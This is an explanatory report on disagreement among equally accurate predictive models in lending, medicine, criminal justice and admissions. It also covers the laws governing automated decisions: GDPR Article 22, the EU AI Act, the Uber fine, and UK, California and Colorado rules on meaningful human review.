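**Self-consistency** is the probability that two different models drawn at random from the set agree about the person. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, calculate it by counting pairs. The set contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, and *n*₁ × *n*₀ of them disagree, so:

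self-consistency = 1 − (*n*₁ × *n*₀) / [*K*(*K* − 1)/2]

**Ambiguity** is the share of people in a population whose conflict ratio is above zero. Frohnapfel and colleagues also propose a stricter version that counts only people whose conflict ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 0.4.

With ten models, the two individual measures work out as follows.

| Votes for and against | Conflict ratio | Self-consistency |
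|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

How much the models appear to disagree can depend heavily on the measure used. Suppose the lender has ten models, and each is wrong about a different 100 of the 1,000 applicants. For every applicant, nine models then make the same prediction and one makes the opposite prediction. The lender could truthfully report that all its applicants face conflicting predictions, or that any two of its models agree on 80% of applicants.

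The accuracy margin within which models count as comparable matters just as much. In one experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues used American survey data to predict whether people had jobs. The best model was 77.6% accurate and the margin was ten percentage points, so a model with only 67.6% accuracy could count as comparable. Black and colleagues cite accuracies of 97.8989% and 97.8990% as an example of functionally indistinguishable models. A wide margin reveals more conflict between models, but some of it comes from including less accurate ones. An applicant has less reason to complain if only a much less accurate model would have approved them.

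Measuring conflict need not take much computation. On a well-known American dataset about reoffending, Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 500 decision trees and found an ambiguity of 48%. An exhaustive search that produced more than two million trees gave 52%. They found it important to vary the training data as well as the model's settings. In a test with artificial data, half the cases were unpredictable by design, but models trained on one fixed sample mostly agreed about them. A conflict ratio of zero may therefore mean only that nobody trained a model that would have disagreed.

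### How much models disagree in practice

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models to classify medical images from five datasets covering abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each combination of dataset and model design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer.

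A prediction counted as unstable if the 50 models did not all agree. With one design, 1.2% of the blood cell images had unstable predictions. With another, 50% of the breast ultrasounds did, so the diagnosis for half of those patients could have depended on a random number.

Calling these models "equally valid" is generous, however, because the breast ultrasound test set had only 156 images, too few to separate good models from mediocre ones. For one design, the best model's error rate was 7.1%, and the method could not distinguish it from models with error rates approaching 17.9%. A second test, which compared the models image by image, found more differences. On abdominal CT scans, it distinguished the best model of one design from all but 12.2% of the alternatives.

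Lockfisch and colleagues then combined models into ensembles of two, five or ten. An ensemble gave a diagnosis only if all its members agreed, and otherwise it abstained so that an expert could look at the image. Accuracy generally improved on the images that the ensembles classified. For one design, two single models agreed on 95.9% of abdominal CT scans, while two ensembles of ten agreed on 97.5% of the scans that both classified. In the same comparison on breast ultrasounds, agreement fell from 90.0% to 87.9%.

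Using abstention to choose cases for experts has two weaknesses. Larger ensembles abstain more often, so they create more work for experts. Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share, which was a particular problem with the chest X-rays. No clinicians took part in the study, so it does not show that experts would have done better on the images the ensembles declined to classify.

Using bigger models sometimes increased stability. On breast ultrasounds, a larger version of one design raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of stable images by 12.8 percentage points. Where the larger version was no more accurate, stability barely changed.

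Singh and Castillo reach a more reassuring conclusion about predictions of reoffending. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and sentence conditions. Their data covered 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each. They defined reoffending as committing a crime within five years of release and returning to prison to serve a sentence for it. They trained simple scoring systems on earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

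The search produced 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between demographic groups. Two models drawn at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people on average, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%. The predictions differed mostly for people close to the line between the two outcomes. The weights on particular features varied widely between models, so the matching predictions did not come from the models being near copies of each other.

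To see how mild this is, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest average self-consistency that any set of models could have. If *r* of the *K* models misjudge someone, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs disagree about that person. Average disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the population. Let *μ* be the average number of models that misjudge a person, and *f* the fractional part of *μ*. Then:

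average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [*μ*(*K* − *μ*) − *f*(1 − *f*)] / [*K*(*K* − 1)/2]

For the lender's two models, *μ* and *f* are both 0.2, and the formula gives 80%, which matches the maximum of 200 disagreements among 1,000 applicants. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the test error of the simplest models in the study, the formula gives about 54%. Singh and Castillo observed a much higher figure, 91%, because their models tended to make the same mistakes.

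The contrast with the medical results is partly due to how disagreement was measured. For the design with unstable predictions on half the breast ultrasounds, two models drawn at random still agreed on 89.4% of images. That is close to the 91% in Catalonia, where at least one model gave a different prediction for about 30% of people. A hospital or prison that reads only one of these figures could easily be too alarmed or too relaxed.

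Singh and Castillo's models also had to meet conditions that many commercial models do not, such as never raising a person's risk score because of progress in rehabilitation. These conditions reduce the number of acceptable models, which may explain some of the agreement. The results come from one prison system and one simple type of model, so a lender using a more complex type would have to measure how much its own models agree.

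### Reporting conflicts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that accuracy across a whole dataset is not enough. Article 11 and Annex IV require a system's developer (the provider) to document the system's accuracy for specific persons. Article 13 requires instructions that cover, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific persons.

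They conclude that conflict ratios are one way to meet these requirements. The provider would train a small, varied set of comparable models and supply them alongside the main one. The organisation using the system (the deployer) could then calculate a conflict ratio for each new applicant and bring in a person when the ratio was high. The provider cannot calculate these ratios alone because it may never learn whom the deployer assesses.

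One weakness in the legal argument is that both provisions refer to specific persons *or groups of persons*, so a provider could argue that accuracy figures by age or sex are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues present conflict ratios as only a possible way to comply, and they accept that their advice to deployers goes beyond what the Act requires. When they wrote, European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for measuring accuracy, and the EU was still considering amendments to the Act.

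The proposal is stronger as a practical measure, because it gives the deployer information that an overall accuracy figure leaves out. But a high conflict ratio shows only that the data do not settle the case for this type of model. A loan officer who sees the same data as the models adds only one more opinion, while an officer who can phone the applicant and ask about a gap in their income might resolve the case.

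Developers can also try to remove the conflict. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, find groups of cases where two models strongly disagree, check which model did worse on similar cases with known outcomes, and correct its predictions. They report that this often brings disagreement close to zero while accuracy remains competitive. It makes sense to fix a model that is demonstrably wrong about a group of applicants before asking a person to step in. However, Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that reconciling models does not by itself fix a bias that all the models share. Developers should keep a record of where the models originally disagreed, since that may still be the best guide to which cases are uncertain.

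### Whether admissions officers pass the differences on

Many organisations show a model's score to a person who makes the final decision. If that person follows the score, the arbitrary choice of model still determines the outcome. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this in a field experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026).

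The university had made standardised tests optional and was receiving more applications, so it introduced a score to help officers decide where to focus. The score ran from 1 to 10 and reflected the predicted chance of admission. No applicant advanced or was eliminated because of the score alone. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters and made every final decision.

The researchers built two models of the same type with the same features, one trained on applications from 2020–21 and the other on applications from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 100 is perfect, the models scored 86.9 and 87.8 on one set of past applications, and 80.9 and 82.0 on another. For each of 19,545 applications, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it was.

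The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%. The average gap across all applicants was about one and a half points on the ten-point scale. The researchers could therefore compare applicants whose officers saw the higher of the two scores with those whose officers saw the lower one.

| Applicants | Number | Effect of showing the higher score (percentage points) | Standard error | *p*-value |
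|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 7,166 | +0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Second model gave the higher score | 7,139 | +0.56 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | +0.42 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

None of these effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. If officers had followed the scores, larger gaps between the models should have produced larger effects, but they did not. Showing the second model's score raised the admission rate by 3.7 percentage points when that score was four points higher, but lowered the rate by 4.7 percentage points when it was five points higher. Among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the average effect was about −0.5 percentage points.

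The experiment shows that officers did not follow the scores mechanically, but the scores may still have had a modest influence. Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. Only about 4% of the applicants with conflicting scores were admitted, so an effect of one point would increase an applicant's chance by about a quarter. The central estimate of 0.42 points would increase it by about a tenth.

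It also cannot show why the scores had so little effect. Officers may have largely ignored them, or used them but discounted small differences. Lee and colleagues take the higher admission rate among higher-scoring applicants as a sign that the scores influenced decisions. But the models learned from the university's past decisions, so their scores would predict admission even if no officer looked at them.

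Lee and colleagues also note that they tested only two models, which differed in the years of data used to build them, and that the disagreements were concentrated among applicants with middling scores. The officers were experienced, had wide discretion and treated the score as a rough signal. A clerk who must justify every departure from a recommendation might let far more of the arbitrary variation between models affect decisions.

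For the university, this is fairly good evidence that people can compensate for the differences between two models when they have other information and real freedom to decide. The experiment did not test whether the officers were consistent with one another, so an applicant might have received a different answer from another officer.

### Whether the law requires a search for a less discriminatory model

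Equally accurate models can differ in how they treat whole groups as well as individuals. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 50 of each would repay. Two models each make 40 mistakes in these 200 decisions. The first wrongly approves 20 men and wrongly rejects 20 women, so it approves 70 men and 30 women. The second wrongly approves 10 men and 10 women, and wrongly rejects 10 of each, so it approves 50 men and 50 women.

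In American law, this matters because of *disparate impact*, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the doctrine began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress later wrote it into employment law. A case normally has three stages. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective alternative that discriminates less.

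Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to look for such alternatives before they use a model in employment, housing or credit. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost every prediction problem has many equally accurate models.
2. These models distribute their errors differently, so some select members of different groups at more similar rates.
3. When a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less impact therefore almost always exists.
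4. Developers are unlikely to find that model unless they search for it, and rejected applicants lack the data and money to search themselves.
5. Civil rights law aims to remove unnecessary barriers, and a disparity that a company could avoid at no cost in accuracy is unnecessary.
6. A company defending a model with a disparate impact should therefore have to show that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one.

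A reasonable search would include testing the model for disparities before and after launch, trying other ways to build it, adopting better alternatives and recording why the search stopped. How much effort is reasonable would depend on the cost, industry practice and the severity of the disparity. In 2024, Black and colleagues called the proposal novel because no court had yet addressed the question.

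The third step is the most open to challenge. Arithmetic shows that errors could fall on different people, but a developer may not be able to build a model that places them there. If comparable models mostly make the same mistakes, as in Catalonia, there may be less room for improvement. Still, Singh and Castillo found models whose error rates differed by no more than about five percentage points between any two groups in the test data. A more complex model that an outside audit had recommended had a gap of 11.4 points in false alarms. Developers should therefore test in each case whether a fairer model exists.

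Another objection is that plaintiffs have traditionally had the legal burden of finding the alternative, and that a company cannot prove none exists. Black and colleagues reply that the company would have to prove only that it searched reasonably. They also cite appeals court decisions from the 1970s in which an available alternative counted against the employer's claim of necessity.

Kim and Eisler (2026) think existing law is already well suited to challenging discrimination by algorithms (*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*). A plaintiff must usually identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. In 2011, the Supreme Court rejected a class action against Walmart partly because thousands of managers had made decisions in their own ways. An algorithm, by contrast, applies one process to everyone, and a plaintiff can propose a specific change and measure its effect. In 2025, a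 federal court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action in *Mobley v. Workday* and called an AI screening system a "unified policy", although this was not a finding of discrimination.

Kim and Eisler see lack of information as the main obstacle. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they can't see how other people fared. Kim and Eisler propose sending fictitious applications to test systems, requiring companies to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to audit. These reforms would also help Black and colleagues' proposal, since a duty to search is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can see the disparity.

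The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases lower priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's employment guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. According to the opinion, employers should be liable only for practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and a practice is justified if it rationally serves a valid business purpose. An accurate hiring model would probably pass that test even if an equally accurate, less discriminatory one were available.

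The opinion also objects that the guidelines push employers into race-based decisions. This seriously challenges a duty to search, because the search compares models by their effects on racial groups. A defender of the duty could answer that the finished model applies the same criteria to every applicant and need not use race. Courts may not accept that answer, especially if an employer chooses a model mainly to reach a particular racial balance.

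Disparate impact law still applies. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face liability. Kim and Eisler add that a later administration can reverse the opinion. The EEOC has decided to stop investigating disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, so enforcement in employment now depends much more on private lawsuits. An employer that skips the search in 2026 faces less risk from the federal government but might still have to explain its choice of model to a court.

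### Who should choose the model

Even without a legal duty, somebody has to choose among the models, and comparing their accuracy won't settle which to use. When the models disagree, Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the comparable models produces. Their reasons are that doubt should favour the accused and that the prisoner is the one harmed by an exaggerated score.

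On the test data, this policy was right about 71.2% of people, compared with 64.6% for the average single model. It was more accurate because it labelled more people as low risk, and most people do not reoffend. The false alarm rate fell from 43.0% to 27.8%, but the share of reoffenders it missed rose from 17.0% to 31.1%. Among the 1,881 people in the test, the policy wrongly labelled about 200 fewer people as likely to reoffend and labelled about 77 more reoffenders as low risk.

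Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much a prisoner's liberty matters relative to the safety of future victims. The same policy would be dangerous for breast ultrasounds, where choosing the most optimistic model could leave a cancer untreated. A bank that followed it would lend to anyone approved by at least one model, and some of those borrowers would default. A data scientist can calculate these consequences but usually has no authority to decide which ones the organisation should accept.

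An accountable person should therefore choose the model before the organisation uses it, and choose again whenever developers retrain it. At the lender, this person might be the head of lending. They need to see how the candidate models differ in false approvals, false rejections and selection rates by group, and how many applicants would get a different decision from another model. They should also decide how to handle those applicants, perhaps by having a loan officer call them or by applying a rule that favours them.

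The choice of model, like a rule fixed in advance, affects thousands of decisions. The lender should record why it chose one model over the others, unless they all have the same effects on every group. Lockfisch and colleagues found that the model they had tuned first was no better than the alternatives they trained later, so a lender would be giving a rejected applicant a poor explanation if it said it used the first model that worked.

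## Decisions that change a person's rights or livelihood

Once the lender has chosen its model, the software could approve or reject every applicant without human review. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts this however accurate the model is. The restriction depends on how the decision affects the applicant, so even someone correctly classified as a bad risk has a right not to have software alone decide the case. Britain, California and Colorado have their own rules, which differ in when they apply and in what they require a person to do.

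### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data, for example to predict their health, reliability or performance at work. The Court of Justice of the EU found in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case, that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

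The Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company that breaks it acts unlawfully even if no customer complains. The article is worded as a "right", which could also have meant that a company may automate until somebody objects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court gave the word a broad meaning that includes a measure affecting someone and even the result of a calculation, so a decision does not have to be a formal letter of refusal.

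A decision is solely automated if nobody is meaningfully involved in making it. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities warned that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, duties or legal status, such as the cancellation of a contract or the refusal of housing benefit. Other effects are harder to classify. The GDPR's examples of decisions people need protection from are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Under the 2018 guidelines, it also matters how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes or discriminates against the person. The sum at stake can be small. In Austria, a phone operator refused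 a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice.

Article 22 protects only human beings. The manufacturer's purchasing agent can reject a valve company without triggering Article 22, but a self-employed technician who loses most of their income when the agent drops them may have a claim. The wording also covers favourable decisions, although the people who benefit have little reason to complain. An automated loan approval, for example, has a legal effect because it creates a duty to repay.

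### Exceptions and safeguards

A company may make a solely automated decision of this kind in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must also provide these rights. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. The company must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

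A person has to take part before the decision is made unless an exception applies, in which case the software can decide first and a person looks at the case only if the applicant asks. A rejected applicant who needs money this week may find that later review much less useful.

The contract exception depends on the meaning of "necessary". A lender has to assess an applicant's finances before it lends, but an employee could do this, so on a strict reading automation is convenient but not necessary. The 2018 guidelines come close to this view, since they do not treat automation as necessary when an effective and less intrusive method exists. But they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to produce a shortlist. Reading 20,000 applications for five minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

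Consent is often a weak alternative. Under the GDPR it must be freely given, and a job applicant who believes that refusing will end their application has little freedom to refuse.

### When a score counts as the decision

Many decisions involve two organisations, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it. *OQ v Land Hessen* began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

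The data protection commissioner in Hesse sided with SCHUFA. The woman appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

The Court's reasoning went as follows:

1. The concept of a decision is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
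2. SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, so the processing is automated.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score affects the applicant significantly.
4. Therefore, when a bank "draws strongly" on the score, calculating it is already an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain the score because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The applicant would therefore have no way to get the explanation she had a right to.

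After this ruling, a credit agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that a German statute on scoring could provide one, because the statute governs how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

Whether a score counts as a decision or only as advice depends on how the bank uses it. Suppose two banks each receive low scores for 100 applicants. One rejects 98 of them. The other asks for payslips, calls the applicants and rejects 55. The score plays a determining role at the first bank but probably not at the second, although the agency did the same work for both. The judgment sets no percentage at which advice becomes a decision, so an agency has to find out how its customers use its scores.

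Having an employee review the score before the lender refuses an applicant changes little if the employee almost always follows the score. By contrast, showing the higher of two scores to the admissions officers whom Lee and colleagues studied barely changed whom they admitted, so it would be hard to argue that the choice of score had decided those applications.

### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

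Article 22 was still in force unamended in late October 2026, but the EU was negotiating over it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have rewritten the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let a controller (the organisation responsible for the data) automate a decision even if a person could have made it, which would have settled the argument about necessity in favour of companies.

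EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. This could matter in court, because under a prohibition a company has to show that an exception applies, and courts tend to read exceptions narrowly. They may read a list of permitted uses more generously.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, restored some of the original structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the change to the article's structure. The Council's later draft from June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. However, its explanatory text keeps the Commission's position on contracts. A controller would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could also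 take it, and if several automated methods worked equally well, the controller should use the less intrusive one.

That clarification would matter more to the lender than the choice between "right" and "condition". Under the strict reading, the lender may have to keep staff involved in assessing loan applications because they are able to do the work. Under the new text, it could automate the assessment and offer human review afterwards. It would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract. A credit check before a loan probably meets that requirement, but a prediction of whether the borrower will want a second loan does not.

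The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it as a simplification of data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations with the European Parliament will start once its members agree their own position. Companies have to follow the existing article until the two institutions adopt a common text.

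### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for the way its software had deactivated drivers' accounts. The fine is the largest so far for automated decisions, and it shows how the article applies when a company has no person in the process.

In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It signed its decision on 17 August 2026 and published it four days later. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022, although some news reports give 2020 as the start.

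During those years, Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. It temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected signs of fraud. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives the examples of taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, and the AP found that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation.

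The Dutch authority (AP) considered each condition of Article 22 met. Deactivating an account was a decision, and CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in it. The effect was significant because drivers without an account could not take rides or earn money through Uber. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The AP also found a separate breach, that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The AP says Uber has since stopped both violations.

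Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. But DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports that Uber said it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. The difference may come from a reporter's paraphrase. On appeal, Uber's internal records should be better evidence than either statement.

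The company also calls the fine disproportionate, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the AP has not published a total. The fine also covers the failure to inform drivers. Dividing it by 126 to get about €6.5 million per driver is therefore misleading.

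The AP based the fine on Uber's turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion here, so Uber's fine was about 46% of the maximum. A much smaller fine might cost a company of Uber's size less than hiring reviewers, though a fine based on turnover can look very large relative to the number of victims.

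Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, so the amount could fall. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines. Uber is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines, of €10 million and €290 million, that came from the same French complaint.

PPC Land suggests that the analysis would have been different under the Commission's version of Article 22. Uber would have had a better argument, because the possibility of human review would no longer count against automation. But it would still have had to show that deactivating drivers automatically was necessary for its contracts with them, and to give them a way to reach a person and contest the result. It would also still have breached its duty to inform drivers.

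On appeal, the judges would have to decide how long a driver can go without income before the effect becomes significant. Permanent removal from a platform plainly affects a driver's livelihood, but a two-hour suspension while the software checks the driver's identity may not. A platform also sometimes has to stop suspected fraud before an employee can review it. In that case, the company could suspend the account for an hour, have a person decide whether to extend the suspension, and pay the driver for lost time if the suspicion was unfounded.

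### Rules with other triggers

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision if a person is properly involved in it. Human involvement usually does not take a system outside the EU's AI Act, because the Act's duties depend on the system's purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including selecting job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating work according to someone's behaviour, assessing creditworthiness and determining access to public benefits. A hiring tool that ranks candidates can therefore fall under the Act even if a manager makes every decision. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people.

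Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell individuals when it uses a system from the list to make, or help make, decisions about them.

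Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. An organisation can comply by monitoring the system and stepping in when necessary, except in remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. An organisation could therefore meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, because a supervisor who only monitors the system has not taken part in the decision to reject a particular applicant.

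The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. On 7 May 2026, Parliament and Council provisionally agreed on fixed dates, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The EU adopted this part of the Omnibus on 29 June, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The delay does not affect Article 22, which already covers many of the same decisions.

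The UK has moved further from a prohibition. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. They apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now make most of these decisions if they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data. The government can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so the test could change without a new Act of Parliament.

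California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. A business must explain its use of the technology in advance and generally let people opt out. For many decisions, it can instead let people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the result.

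The state legislature has also tried to regulate dismissal by software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill, SB 7, in October 2025, and legislators took up the idea again in 2026 with SB 947. Its central principle is that an employer should not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. When an employer relied mainly on the software, SB 7 would have required a human reviewer to look beyond its output for other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.

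Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the state's 2024 AI law. It applies when technology materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home, a loan or insurance. After an adverse outcome, the person can ask for human review and reconsideration, but only to the extent "commercially reasonable". Suppose a lender expects to earn $30 from a small loan and a careful review costs $50. The lender could argue that reviewing the refusal is not commercially reasonable. Applicants for the smallest loans, who may also be the poorest, would then be the least likely to get a human review.

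| Rule | What triggers it | When a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Before the decision, or on request if an exception applies |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk use, even if a person decides | While the system operates, with power to override or stop it |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Usually afterwards, on request |
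| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Through an opt-out or, for many decisions, an appeal |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | After an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable |

These rules bind both businesses and public bodies in some places, but only businesses in others. Officials also have to stay within the powers that a statute gives them, which is a separate restriction on automation.

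### What counts as meaningful involvement

California's privacy rules define human involvement most clearly. To count as involved in a decision, a person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review that output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Each of these elements appears in European sources too. The 2018 guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The AI Act stresses interpretation, competence and authority. PPC Land reports that the AP's draft guidance of March 2025 adds that reviewers must use their power to overrule the software when a case warrants it.

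A reviewer therefore needs to understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. Unlike the definition of an accountable person, these requirements don't explicitly include time. But a reviewer with too many cases can't consider the relevant information in each one, so a heavy workload can prevent a reviewer from meeting the requirements even though none of these rules sets a maximum.

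Suppose the lender gives one employee 300 cases a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. On paper, the employee has the understanding and authority to review them. They have had good training and know that a score of 40 means a 40% chance of default among similar borrowers, and their job description allows them to reverse any recommendation.

A reviewer who sees only the score and the data that produced it has nothing to add. If the screen also links to payslips, bank statements and a letter explaining a gap in the applicant's income, reading them might take six minutes. At that pace, 300 cases a day would take 30 hours, which is enough work for nearly four full-time reviewers. A single reviewer must therefore be skipping most of the evidence in most cases, and a regulator would have good grounds for treating those decisions as solely automated.

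The count of 300 cases a day is not enough to establish whether the reviewer is examining them properly, because some cases take only ten seconds, such as an application from a 15-year-old to whom the lender cannot lawfully lend. If 200 of the day's cases were like this, the reviewer would have more than four minutes for each of the others. The lender should be able to show from its records which files the reviewer opened, how long they spent on each and what they changed. If a reviewer changed only two of the last 6,000 recommendations, these records would help the lender tell whether the model is excellent or the reviewer has stopped checking its recommendations.

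The lender could also send only proposed refusals to the reviewer. If the model recommends refusing 60 of the 300 applicants, the reviewer has eight minutes for each of them. The 240 approvals would then be solely automated and would need an exception, most likely the one for contracts. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it still depends on the reviewer being free to disagree with the model. If a manager questions every reversal but never an agreement, the reviewer will soon learn that agreeing is safer.

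### Whether the rules reward token review

Article 22 applies only when a decision is solely automated, so a company has a reason to add a human reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't improve the decisions. Suppose a company decides 6,000 cases a month and pays reviewers €30 an hour. Reviewing each case for 96 seconds costs €4,800 a month, while reviewing each for six minutes costs €18,000. If regulators accept the shorter review, the company saves €13,200 a month and also avoids the duties that come with automated decisions.

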